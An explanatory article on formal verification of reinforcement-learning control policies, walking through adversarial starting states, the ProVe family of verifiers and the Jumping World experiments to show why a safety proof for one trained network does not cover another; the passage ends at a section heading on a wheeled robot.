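# Adversarial starting states for reinforcement-learning control policies, and why a safety proof for one model does not cover another

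## Trained policies, safety properties and what a proof covers

A control policy is a rule that turns what a machine observes into what it does next. A wheeled robot's policy, for example, may take in distances from a laser scanner and output a speed and a turning rate. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network trained by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Such a policy can finish thousands of test runs without an accident and still output a dangerous action on a small set of inputs that the tests never produced. Formal verification looks for those inputs without relying on chance. A program called a verifier either proves that no input in a given set leads to the dangerous action or returns one that does.

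A verifier works on one network at a time, but anyone who trains policies soon has many. This raises two questions. The first is whether an input or starting position that breaks one policy also breaks another (transfer of failures). The second is whether a property proved for one network also holds for another without a new proof (transfer of a result). People often confuse these questions, but answering the first does not generally answer the second.

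### The policy and its training

A trained policy is a mathematical function, which Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as N, with input x and parameters θ. The input lists the observations, and the parameters are the network's weights and biases, often thousands of numbers even in a small network. Once training ends, θ is fixed, so the same x always gives the same output. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Some policies output a score for each action, and the robot carries out the action with the highest score. Others output the robot's speed directly.

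At each time step t, the environment returns a reward r_t that depends on what the agent has just done, for example +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over all steps, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Safety is only one more term in this sum. A collision penalty affects the weights through collisions that occur during training, or that the algorithm has learned to predict from them, and it places no hard limit on what the policy may output.

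Training a policy also involves a good deal of chance, beginning with the initial weights. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a training run. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm) to train a simulated quadrotor to hover, five times with one seed and five times with five different seeds, with everything else unchanged. Corresponding snapshots, which are copies of the policy saved at the same point in training, had identical parameters in all the same-seed runs but never across different seeds. The same-seed runs all ended with a total reward of 18.43 per episode, while the others averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. Exact repetition required special software because the usual link between the Gazebo robot simulator and a training program introduces variable delays, so repeated runs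 drift apart even from the same starting point.

On harder tasks, the seed can determine whether training works. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one of them, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed. A developer would notice those failures and discard the networks. Two networks with different weights but the same good score pose a harder safety problem.

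### What the reward leaves open

Two policies can earn the same expected reward and still behave differently, because expected reward is averaged only over the trajectories that each policy produces. The network's output in states outside those trajectories does not affect the average. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called these off-policy states, meaning states that an agent could encounter but does not when it follows its own policy from its usual start. Some of what a network learns in its training states carries over to nearby states, but how much and in which direction depends on chance and the training data.

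Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, show the effect in small mazes. In one, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour. A trained policy takes a different path for each colour, so the agent's position is then enough to identify the right goal, and the network can ignore the signal. After training policies with PPO, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which slid the agent from one path to the other. Returns dropped, although every position the agent passed through was also possible in the original maze. In a second maze, the agent had to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. During training it always started at the key's end. The PPO policies also did badly when the agent started near the door without the key, because they had come to rely on position to tell whether it had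 the key.

DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of older experience, did produce policies that coped with the changed mazes, as long as the store was large. In the signal maze, cutting the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000 brought the failure back. Success depended on how wide a range of journeys the training data contained. The mazes are toys, as Suau and colleagues say. Policies that failed in them only failed to finish a task, and nobody was in danger.

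A more recent experiment separates the seed from the rest of training. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks, each with its own seed, to drive a simulated taxi. All learned from the same list of correct decisions for completing five jobs. They used a model checker, a program that works through the reachable states of a finite environment, to prove that 82 of the networks behaved identically on the five-job task. They then tested five of these on seven jobs. One policy finished all seven with probability 1, one with probability 0.94, one with probability 0.18, and two never did. These networks learned by imitation, so the result doesn't measure what reinforcement learning does to a policy. If anything, it isolates the effect of the seed more cleanly, because the networks had identical data and provably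 identical behaviour on five jobs, so only the seed could explain their differences on seven.

### The verification problem

A safety property states that for every input in a given set, the policy never gives a given unsafe output. Corsi and colleagues give a verifier three items: the network N, a condition P that picks out the inputs, and a condition Q that describes the unsafe output. The verifier looks for an input x that makes both P(x) and Q(N(x)) true. If one exists, it returns SAT (satisfiable) with that x as a counterexample. Otherwise it returns UNSAT. Because Q describes the unsafe output, SAT means the policy violates the property and UNSAT means the property holds.

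Their small example is a network with two inputs and one output, and the desired property is that its output stays below 10. The input condition P allows every input, and the output condition Q is that the output is at least 10. The network outputs 11 on the input (2, −1), so the answer is SAT and the property is false for that network.

A violating input is any input that satisfies P and makes the policy give the unsafe output. The counterexample is the violating input that the verifier returned, and there may be infinitely many others. An UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing can do.

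A program can check infinitely many inputs because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Once a solver has fixed which side every ReLU in the network is on, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and the search for a violation becomes a set of linear inequalities. The difficulty is the number of cases, since n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the worst-case computation for exact solving grows exponentially with the size of the network. Practical verifiers avoid much of this computation by bounding the output over a whole region of inputs. They split the region, or fix the side of a ReLU, only where the bound is too loose to determine whether a violation is possible.

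All of this needs access to the weights. Auditing is much harder for someone who can only feed a policy inputs and watch its outputs. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) identifies conditions under which such an auditor provably has difficulty detecting behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, even though the policy collects close to the maximum reward.

### Two networks with the same reward

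Suppose a vehicle drives towards an obstacle. Its only observation is the distance d to the obstacle. If the network's output is positive, the vehicle drives on by 0.05; otherwise it stops. Two networks are available:

A(d) = d − 0.2

B(d) = d − 0.2 + 40 · [ReLU(d − 0.04) − 2 · ReLU(d − 0.05) + ReLU(d − 0.06)]

The bracket in B is zero up to d = 0.04, rises to 0.01 at d = 0.05, falls back to zero at d = 0.06 and stays there. Multiplied by 40, it adds a narrow spike of height 0.4 to A's straight line. Everywhere else the two networks have the same output.

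| Distance d | Output of A | Output of B | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | drives on | drives on |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | stops | stops |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | stops | stops |
| 0.055 | −0.145 | 0.055 | stops | drives on |
| 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.25 | stops | drives on |
| 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.16 | stops | stops |

Training and testing would ordinarily start the vehicle at a distance of 1. From there, it makes sixteen moves and stops at 0.2 under either network. From any other start beyond 0.2, it stops between 0.15 and 0.2, also under either network. Networks A and B move the vehicle identically at every step of these runs, so any reward function gives them the same reward, and no number of ordinary test runs can distinguish them.

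For the safety property "never drive on when d is at most 0.1", P is 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.1 and Q is "the output is positive". For A, the largest output on this range is −0.1, at d = 0.1, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

A solver has to check B piece by piece. Below 0.04 and above 0.06, there is no spike and B agrees with A. On the rising side, between 0.04 and 0.05, the output is d − 0.2 + 40(d − 0.04) = 41d − 1.8, which is positive when d is above 1.8/41, or about 0.0439. On the falling side, between 0.05 and 0.06, the output is d − 0.2 + 40(0.06 − d) = 2.2 − 39d, which is positive when d is below 2.2/39, or about 0.0564. The answer is therefore SAT, and 0.05 is one counterexample a solver could return. The violating inputs fill an interval about 0.0125 wide, which is 12.5% of the checked range. This percentage is the Adversarial Rate, which the ProVe algorithm computes for real networks.

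If the vehicle starts at 0.05 and network B controls it, it drives forward 0.05 and hits the obstacle. This makes 0.05 an adversarial starting state for B, because running the policy in its environment from there ends in a safety violation, while running it from ordinary starting states does not. If network A controls the vehicle, it stays at 0.05.

### One decision and a whole run

The property about A and B concerns a single decision and does not cover how far the vehicle moves. Checking it is single-step verification, which checks one output of the policy without modeling what happens afterwards. Closed-loop verification checks the policy together with a model of its environment over many steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, gives the next state as f(x, π(x)), where π is the policy and f is the rule by which the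 environment turns a state and an action into the next state. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) list what a full closed-loop statement needs, including a set of initial states, a time step, a number of steps and a set of unsafe states for each step. The avoid part of their safety condition holds if no trajectory from any initial state reaches an unsafe state at any step.

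Whether a violation of the single-step property leads to a collision depends partly on the length of each move. If each move is 0.01 instead of 0.05, Network B still drives on from a start at 0.05, so the property still fails. But the vehicle then stops at 0.04, where the output is −0.16, without hitting the obstacle. With moves of 0.05, only starts between 0.0439 and 0.05 lead to a collision, which is about half of the violating interval. From 0.055, for example, the vehicle moves to 0.005 and stops just short of the obstacle.

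The opposite case is worse. Suppose each move is 0.25 and network A, which has the proof, controls the vehicle. From a distance of 1, the vehicle moves to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25. At 0.25, A's output is 0.05, which is positive, so the vehicle drives on and hits the obstacle. The proof is still correct because it only rules out driving on at distances of 0.1 or less, and the vehicle drove on at 0.25.

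Marzari and colleagues describe this gap in general terms. A policy influences the states it later reaches, so small errors can accumulate, and a policy that looks robust at every step may still fail over a long horizon. Single-step methods do not account for this, but they are the most mature tools, and only three entries in the survey's comparison of methods cover several steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-delivery system, states outright that tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time.

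*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys closed-loop proof methods that compute, step by step, a set containing every state the system could reach, and then check whether the set includes an unsafe one. These methods rely on highly accurate, deterministic models of the environment and have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems. The state of the art in September 2026 fits that description. Akinwande and colleagues tested their solver on 12 standard problems. The specifications hold in eight of these, and the solver certified six of the eight, more than any other tool. No tool in the comparison certified the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. A safe system can still get an inconclusive result, because the computed set is deliberately too large and may include unsafe states that the system can never reach.

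A closed-loop proof also depends on where the runs begin. With moves of 0.05 and starts limited to distances beyond 0.2, network B is provably safe because it always stops between 0.15 and 0.2. The proof no longer holds if a start at 0.05 is also permitted. Searching for an unsafe start like this is a separate and easier task, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. It succeeds if it finds a single bad trajectory, but failing to find one does not prove that the network is safe.

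### One set of weights

The verifier proved for A that d − 0.2 is not positive for any distance d between 0 and 0.1. The proof covers every distance in that range, but only for A's weight of 1 and bias of −0.2. Replacing these with B's weights gives a different statement, which is false. The proof doesn't use the training algorithm, the reward function or the test score, so it doesn't extend to another network that shares them with A. Similarly, a proof for one snapshot from a training run doesn't cover another if even a single update between them has changed the weights. Closed-loop proofs are also specific to one network, because the reachable states depend on what that network outputs at each step.

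To cover a whole family of networks, a proof must also hold for every setting of the weights in that family. Alternatively, one can prove that the guarantee carries over to any network that meets a certain condition, then show that the new network meets it.

Someone built the spike in B by hand, and perhaps training hardly ever produces one like it. The proof for A is no evidence about this either way. The only way to find out is to train many networks and check each of them. Corsi and colleagues did this on a small scale with networks that differed only in their random initial weights. They found the unsafe inputs in different places from one network to the next, and concluded that an analysis of one model cannot establish the safety of others.

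The two questions about transfer are also separate because networks can be unsafe at different inputs. A third network, C, has the same spike moved to 0.08. At B's counterexample, 0.05, C outputs −0.15 and the vehicle stops. At 0.08, C outputs 0.28 and the vehicle drives on, while with B it stops. Neither network fails on the other's counterexample, yet the property is false for both. It would therefore be wrong to declare C safe because it doesn't fail on B's violating inputs.

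Trying B's counterexample on another network is still worthwhile because it takes only one evaluation. If that network also drives on at 0.05, the property is false for it too, and no verifier is needed to show this. If it stops, the property remains open until someone runs the verification on that network's own weights.

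## A grid world: unsafe inputs that testing missed

Corsi and colleagues wanted to find out whether ordinary training leaves spikes like network B's in a policy. They built a small grid world called Jumping World, trained policies in it until the policies stopped colliding, and then used a verifier to search each network's inputs. They first posted the results in 2024 and revised them in 2026.

### The task and its one rule

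An agent moves across a grid, one cell at a time, towards a target cell. Obstacles fill some of the other cells, and the obstacles and target change position between episodes (runs from start to finish). The policy network has eight inputs: the agent's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates, and readings from four sensors that detect an obstacle in the next cell to the left, right, above or below. The network scores a move in each of the four directions, and the agent makes the move with the highest score. A move always takes the agent into the neighbouring cell, so the agent collides if that cell holds an obstacle.

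The standard network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and 1,476 weights and biases in all. Corsi and colleagues trained it with PPO. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for every other step, so a shorter path to the target gives a higher total reward.

The position readings carry random noise of up to 0.5 along each axis, where 1 is the width of a cell, so the policy can tell which cell the agent is in but not where in the cell. The noise turns each cell into a small square of possible readings, and the verifier checks the whole square. Without the noise, the policy would receive only a finite number of different inputs, and a violation would have to fall exactly on one of them. Corsi and colleagues concede that the noise is "somewhat artificial" and describe it as a proof of concept. They also call it Gaussian, although a Gaussian has no upper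 limit and this noise stops at 0.5.

The safety property is that when a sensor detects an obstacle on one side, the policy must not choose to move to that side. The input condition P fixes that sensor reading and lets the position and the target vary. The output condition Q is that the move towards the obstacle gets the highest score. The rule depends only on that one input, so a programmer could write a controller that obeys it in a few lines.

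In this environment, the single-step property is enough for closed-loop safety. The agent can only collide by moving into an adjacent obstacle, and its sensors detect every such obstacle, so network A's problem with long moves does not arise. A policy with an Adversarial Rate of 0% therefore cannot collide from any start, however long it runs.

### How ProVe measures the unsafe share

The main tool in the experiment was ProVe (short for Property Verifier), which Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced three years earlier. They called the quantity it computes the violation rate. It is the same quantity as the Adversarial Rate. (Readers who go back to the 2021 paper should know that SAT there means the property holds, the reverse of the later convention.)

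ProVe starts with interval propagation. It feeds a range of values into each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. If an input lies between l and u, its product with a weight w ranges from w·l to w·u when w is positive, and from w·u to w·l when w is negative. ProVe adds up the low ends and the high ends separately, adds the bias to both sums and applies ReLU to both. In an example from Corsi and colleagues, two inputs range from 0 to 1 and the calculated output range is −5 to 9. This proves that the output never exceeds 10, but not whether it always stays below 5, because the highest real output may be well below 9.

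The computed range can be far wider than the real one. For distances d from 0 to 0.1, network B's three ReLU terms, ReLU(d − 0.04), ReLU(d − 0.05) and ReLU(d − 0.06), range from zero up to 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. All three depend on the same d, but interval propagation treats them as if they varied independently. It combines the largest values of the first and third with the smallest value of the second, and computes an output range of −4.2 to 3.9. The real outputs lie between −0.2 and 0.25.

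ProVe deals with this by cutting the input range in half and starting again on each half, since a narrower range leaves less room for the error. For network B, the unsafe output is a positive one. If the highest possible output on a piece is zero or less, the whole piece is safe. If the lowest possible output is above zero, every input in the piece is a violating input. If neither holds, ProVe cuts again. These are some of the pieces it would go through:

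| Distances | Lowest possible output | Highest possible output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | −4.2 | 3.9 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.025 | −0.2 | −0.175 | safe |
| 0.025 to 0.05 | −0.175 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0.0375 to 0.05 | −0.1625 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0.04375 to 0.05 | −0.00625 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0.046875 to 0.05 | 0.121875 | 0.25 | violating |

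Further cuts get closer to 0.0439, where the violations begin. ProVe then adds up the widths of the violating pieces and divides by the width of the whole range. For network B, this gives 12.5%, the same as the earlier algebra. With several inputs, the pieces are boxes, and ProVe adds up their volumes instead.

When a policy scores several moves, ProVe compares the ranges of their scores. If the highest possible score for "left" is below the lowest possible score for some other move, the agent never moves left anywhere in that piece. If the lowest possible score for "left" is above the highest possible score of every other move, the agent always moves left. If neither is true because the ranges overlap, ProVe cuts the piece into smaller ones and compares again.

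This can take many cuts, even where the network is safe. Between 0.075 and 0.1, network B is just d − 0.2, but plain intervals prove it safe only after ProVe has cut that quarter of the range into 32 pieces. Verifiers that carry a formula in the inputs from layer to layer would prove the whole stretch safe without cutting it. ProVe uses cruder bounds because its pieces don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can check many of them at the same time. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli timed ProVe and Neurify, a verifier with tighter bounds, on 15 standard properties of ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify took 25,527, but most of the difference came from one slow property, and Neurify was faster on several of the quick ones.

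ProVe could keep cutting forever along the border between safe and unsafe inputs, so the user sets a smallest size, ε, at which it stops. Corsi and colleagues describe ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, which means the undecided pieces along the border can make an Adversarial Rate somewhat too high.

### Twenty-five policies without a collision

Corsi and colleagues trained policies from five seeds and took five snapshots from each training run, for a total of 25 policies. They tested each policy for 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 moves per policy and three million altogether. None of the policies collided, so by ordinary testing standards they were ready to use.

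ProVe found violating inputs in all 25 policies, with Adversarial Rates from 0.05% to 0.09%. Corsi and colleagues then ran the policies from starting states sampled in the near-violation region, close to the inputs ProVe had found. The adversarial collision rate was between 1.1% and 2.1%. An agent in this grid can only collide by breaking the rule, so these collisions show that the Adversarial Rates did not come entirely from small regions that ProVe left undecided.

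If the roughly 120,000 test steps had sampled the checked set evenly, a policy with an Adversarial Rate of 0.09% would have made about 108 unsafe moves (120,000 × 0.0009), and a policy at 0.05% about 60. Every unsafe move in Jumping World is a collision, and the tests recorded no collisions, so the test runs must have visited the checked set very unevenly.

That calculation counts too many steps as samples. The property only concerns inputs in which a sensor detects an obstacle, so only the steps that the agent spent beside an obstacle should count. If that was one step in ten, the expected number of unsafe moves at 0.09% falls to about 11, and the chance of seeing none is only about 1 in 49,000. If it was one step in a hundred, the expected number is about 1, and a single policy would make no unsafe moves about a third of the time. Even then, all 25 policies together would have made at least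 15 unsafe moves on average, and the chance of seeing none would be below one in a million.

The unevenness may arise partly because a trained policy takes short paths, so it seldom produces some combinations of position, target and obstacles, while ProVe weights every combination equally. If the noise is Gaussian, tests also produce more readings near the middle of a cell than near its edge. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli had seen the same pattern in 2021 with CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They plotted the states reached over 10,000 episodes next to the violating inputs that ProVe had found, and the violations lay in states the policy rarely reached.

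Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification can find inputs that even extensive random sampling cannot. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because their random sampling consisted of running the policy. Drawing inputs evenly from the checked set and evaluating the network on each, without running the agent, should find a violation about once in every 1,100 to 2,000 draws at these rates. On a network this small, that takes a computer well under a second, though sampling can't prove that a violation rate is zero.

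The collision rate from starts near violations, 1.1% to 2.1%, is clearly higher than the rate from ordinary starts, even if it seems low for starts chosen to cause trouble. A policy that collided in 1.1% of ordinary episodes would have only about a 0.4% chance of getting through 500 of them without a collision. Noise is one likely reason most runs from near violations still ended well. It changes with every reading, so an agent that starts close to a violating input may get a harmless reading at the first step and move away.

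The Adversarial Rate describes a network over a set of inputs, but risk also depends on where the agent starts and how many decisions it makes. In 2021, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli called the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, which is true only if a running policy encounters violating inputs less often than uniform sampling would. The bound held in their comparison of six aircraft networks that had all reached the maximum reward: the network with a violation rate of about 50% had a collision estimate of 14.21%, and the network with a violation rate of about 5% had a collision estimate of 0.72%. It also held for ordinary starts in Jumping World, where the tests produced no collisions. It fails for starts near a violation, where the collision rate of 1.1% is more than ten times the violation rate of 0.09%.

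Corsi and colleagues say they kept only policies with a success rate of at least 95%, to rule out poor training as the cause of the violations, but the success rates they list for the same experiment are between 91% and 94%. The unsuccessful episodes ended in endless loops, which they don't count as safety violations, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the result of zero collisions. But a policy that walks in circles in 6% to 9% of its episodes has not fully learned the task, and that could explain some of its unsafe inputs.

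### Different cells for different seeds

Two of the eight inputs are the agent's coordinates, so the violations can be drawn on the grid. Corsi and colleagues used ProVe to compute an Adversarial Rate in each cell for the five best seeds. These five policies had the same settings and differed only in their initial weights. The environment gave no reason to expect a pattern, since the simulator places obstacles uniformly at random across the grid, and Corsi and colleagues describe every cell as equally challenging.

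The heat maps nevertheless differed a lot. Some policies had far more violating inputs than others, and these inputs were concentrated in different cells for different policies. Since the task treats the cells alike, the differences must come from the networks. This is direct evidence that finding no violations in part of the grid for one policy does not show that another policy is safe there. It is only suggestive about whether failures transfer, since two policies can break the same property on different inputs, as networks B and C did. Settling that requires testing one policy's violating inputs on another, as Corsi and colleagues did with their wheeled robots.

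If the maps show that a policy's violations lie close together, a developer can add a shield, a separate program that overrides the policy, and switch it on only in that part of the grid. Scattered violations would need a shield that interferes nearly everywhere.

### Different cells twenty updates later

Changing the seed changes the whole network. Snapshots from one training run allow a finer comparison, because the later network develops from the earlier one. Corsi and colleagues trained five new policies, picked the one that performed best and mapped it at updates 440, 460, 480 and 500. (They mention five snapshots but show four, which matches an interval of 20 over the last 60 updates.) The snapshots were hard to tell apart in tests.

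Each map has eight rows and eight columns. Corsi and colleagues give no unit for the cell values, so the values are useful only for comparing cells.

| Update | Highest cell value | Where it is | Share of the total in the lower half of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 0.069 | bottom row, second column | 78% |
| 460 | 0.046 | bottom row, second column | 67% |
| 480 | 0.032 | second row from the bottom, second column | 45% |
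| 500 | 0.034 | second row from the top, seventh column | about 48% |

The worst cell at update 500 is almost diagonally across the grid from the worst cell at update 440. At update 440, the cell that would be worst at update 500 had a value of 0.001, among the lowest on that map. Its value then rose to 0.006, 0.020 and finally 0.034. The total over all cells fell by about half between updates 440 and 460, but had risen most of the way back by update 500.

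Corsi and colleagues write that slightly different models may have completely different unsafe regions. The changes in their own results look more gradual. Each map resembles the one before it, and nearly every cell has some violations in every snapshot, so it is mainly the concentration of violations that moves. Still, that concentration crossed the grid within 60 updates. The reward had levelled off during this period, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one snapshot to another. Someone who verified the policy at update 440 and released the one from update 500 would have put safeguards in the wrong corner of the grid.

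The detailed numbers come from a single training run, but other work has found the instability too. In 2021, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli tracked the violation rate during training for a navigation robot and a robot arm. They found policies with equal success but very different violation rates, and on average, safety got worse in the last stage of training. They attributed this to the reward, since policies that learn shorter paths also take more dangerous actions. This instability could make violations hard to remove by training, because fixing one unsafe region may create another.

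### Network size and activation function

Corsi and colleagues also asked whether a developer can lower the Adversarial Rate by changing the network's design. They trained networks of four sizes on Jumping World and on the wheeled-robot task from the same paper, then averaged the Adversarial Rates of the four best-performing models of each size. The ± figures show the spread.

| Hidden layers | Jumping World (%) | Wheeled robot (%) |
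|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.69 ± 1.35 |
| 4 layers of 128 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 2.14 ± 1.03 |
| 4 layers of 256 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 2.52 ± 1.58 |
| 6 layers of 256 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 4.59 ± 0.73 |

The averages rise with size on both tasks, and Corsi and colleagues recommend small networks for safety-critical work. In Jumping World, the largest network has about 225 times as many weights and biases as the smallest and roughly twice the Adversarial Rate. On the robot task, the first three sizes overlap so much that only the largest network stands out. (The text gives the range of sizes as 32 to 528 hidden neurons. Six layers of 256 make 1,536.)

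Four models per size is a small sample, and the measured rate depends on which models are averaged. One design, two layers of 32 ReLUs on Jumping World, also appears in their comparison of activation functions, where they averaged the five best seeds. Its rate is 0.05% there and 0.09% here. That difference is bigger than the step from the smallest network to the next one up. It doesn't erase the overall rise to 0.20%, but it makes the smaller steps hard to trust.

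Part of the rise could also come from how it was measured. Interval bounds get looser with each layer, so ProVe may leave more pieces undecided at its smallest size when the network is deep. A tool that over-approximates the unsafe region would count those pieces as unsafe. A verifier that decides every piece exactly would remove this doubt.

The results for activation functions point in no particular direction:

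| Activation function | Jumping World (%) | Wheeled robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 1.85 ± 0.54 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 1.66 ± 0.24 |
| Tanh | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 1.05 ± 0.98 |
| Swish | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 2.84 ± 0.13 |

Tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, has the highest Adversarial Rate in Jumping World and the lowest on the robot, and the reverse is true of Swish, a smoothed version of ReLU. A fifth function, the sigmoid, was excluded because none of its policies reached the success cutoff. Corsi and colleagues advise developers to choose whichever function earns the most reward and not to worry about its effect on the Adversarial Rate. That seems right, at least for these two tasks, since a developer who picked Swish for its low rate in the grid world would have got the highest rate on the robot.

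### Why counting violations is hard

ProVe can divide up the whole input set of Jumping World because the set has few dimensions and the network is small. In general, counting all of a network's violating inputs is much harder than finding one. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that this problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, along with counting the solutions of a logic formula. A polynomial-time method for it would imply that P = NP. They reused the construction from the proof that verification is NP-complete. In that construction, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so the number of violating inputs equals the number of solutions.

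Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box contains any violating input and, if so, whether it also contains any safe one. If it contains both, the method halves the box and repeats the checks on each half, until every box is entirely safe or entirely violating. In a toy example with two input variables, each read to two decimal places, it finds 8,951 violating inputs out of 10,201 (87.7%). On networks with two input variables and two layers of 32 ReLUs, it took more than three hours. With five input variables, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

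Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation, CountingProVe, which follows a single path through the boxes instead of all of them. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the box at their median so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s such cuts, the box is small enough for an exact count. CountingProVe then estimates the count for the whole set by doubling this count once for each cut, to make up for the discarded halves.

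Badly balanced cuts can make a single estimate far off, but the estimates average out to the true rate. CountingProVe multiplies each estimate by a safety margin of 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number, which lowers the average to 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, each lowered estimate exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all t estimates are. This gives a lower limit on the rate that is correct with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt), which is just over 99% for β = 0.02 and t = 350. For an upper limit, CountingProVe runs the same procedure on the safe inputs and subtracts the result from 100%.

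CountingProVe works well for rates like 20% or 50%. It took about two hours on the networks with five inputs, which the exact count could not handle. But the intervals it returned in these experiments were between 2.4 and 4.8 percentage points wide, and for one of the ACAS Xu networks the interval ran from 0.45% to 5.01%. Corsi and colleagues report that CountingProVe performs poorly at rates of about 1% or less, and the safety margin explains much of this. With β = 0.02, the estimate of the safe share averages at most 98.6% of its true value, so the upper limit on the violation rate averages about 1.4% or more, even for a network with no violations. Sampling violating inputs is also slow when only one input in 2,000 is violating. For Jumping World, Corsi and colleagues used CountingProVe only as a first pass, and whenever it gave a rate below 1% they ran a full analysis with ProVe or with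 Marabou, another verifier.

### Faster maps of the unsafe region

A count gives the size of the unsafe region, but making a heat map or a shield requires its location. Mapping the region exactly is at least as hard as counting, because an exact map also gives the volume. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that no deterministic polynomial-time method can estimate even the size to within a constant factor unless P = NP. The newer tools therefore leave out part of the region, allow a small error, or both.

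*PREMAP* (2024) replaces the network's output with linear functions that provably lie below or above it. These give an inner shape, which leaves out part of the region but contains only inputs guaranteed to belong to it, and an outer shape, which contains the whole region. To tighten the fit, *PREMAP* splits the input set in two or fixes which side of zero a ReLU's input is on, choosing each split by its effect on volume.

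ε-ProVe, the tool from the 2023 mapping paper, gives up that guarantee for speed. It draws random inputs from a box and looks at the lowest and highest outputs among them. If all the outputs are safe, it marks the box as safe. If all are unsafe, it marks the box as unsafe, and if they are mixed, it cuts the box. The justification is a statistical result from 1942 by Samuel Wilks. If n random inputs from a box are all safe, then at least a share R of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − R^n. For R = 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, n has to be 1,379.

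*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, which uses the same statistics with fewer boxes. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running them through the network, then trains many small decision trees to separate the inputs by label. Each tree divides the input set into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only inputs with the wanted label, draws fresh inputs from any box that holds too few, and discards a box if even one fresh input has the other label. The fresh draws cut the error on two of the test tasks from about 3.5% to 0.3%.

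The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these tools on an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark (VCAS) and three reinforcement-learning tasks. Each cell below gives the running time and, in brackets, the share of the region the tool covered. The coverage target was 90% for the first and last tasks and 75% for the middle two.

| Tool | VCAS | CartPole | Lunar lander | Dubin's rejoin (aircraft formation) |
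|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 6,352 s (100%) | – | – | – |
| PREMAP | 12.8 s (90.8%) | 32.4 s (75.5%) | 85.4 s (75.1%) | 656 s (78.7%) |
| ε-ProVe | 0.65 s (90.5%) | 2 s (76.5%) | 12.2 s (76.5%) | 260 s (85.0%) |
| RF-ProVe | 0.3 s (90.5%) | 4.5 s (76.8%) | 59 s (75.6%) | 66 s (90.1%) |

The exact method could not handle the networks in the last three columns. On the hardest task, only RF-ProVe reached its target. PREMAP ran for eleven minutes without reaching it, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems after producing 4,929 boxes, while RF-ProVe needed 136. ε-ProVe was fastest on CartPole and the lunar lander. The exact method and PREMAP return regions without error, while the other two had error rates of up to 0.5%.

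Such an error is harmless in these benchmarks, where the region to map is all the inputs on which the network prefers one particular action, usually a large part of the input set. It would be a serious problem in Jumping World, where the violations fill less than 0.1% of the checked set. If a policy had an Adversarial Rate of 0.05%, there would be about a 50% chance that 1,379 random inputs from the checked set were all safe. ε-ProVe would then mark the whole set as safe. It would be true that at least 99.5% of the set is safe, as that verdict implies, but the policy could still collide.

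## A wheeled robot: starting near a violation, and trying one model's violations on others

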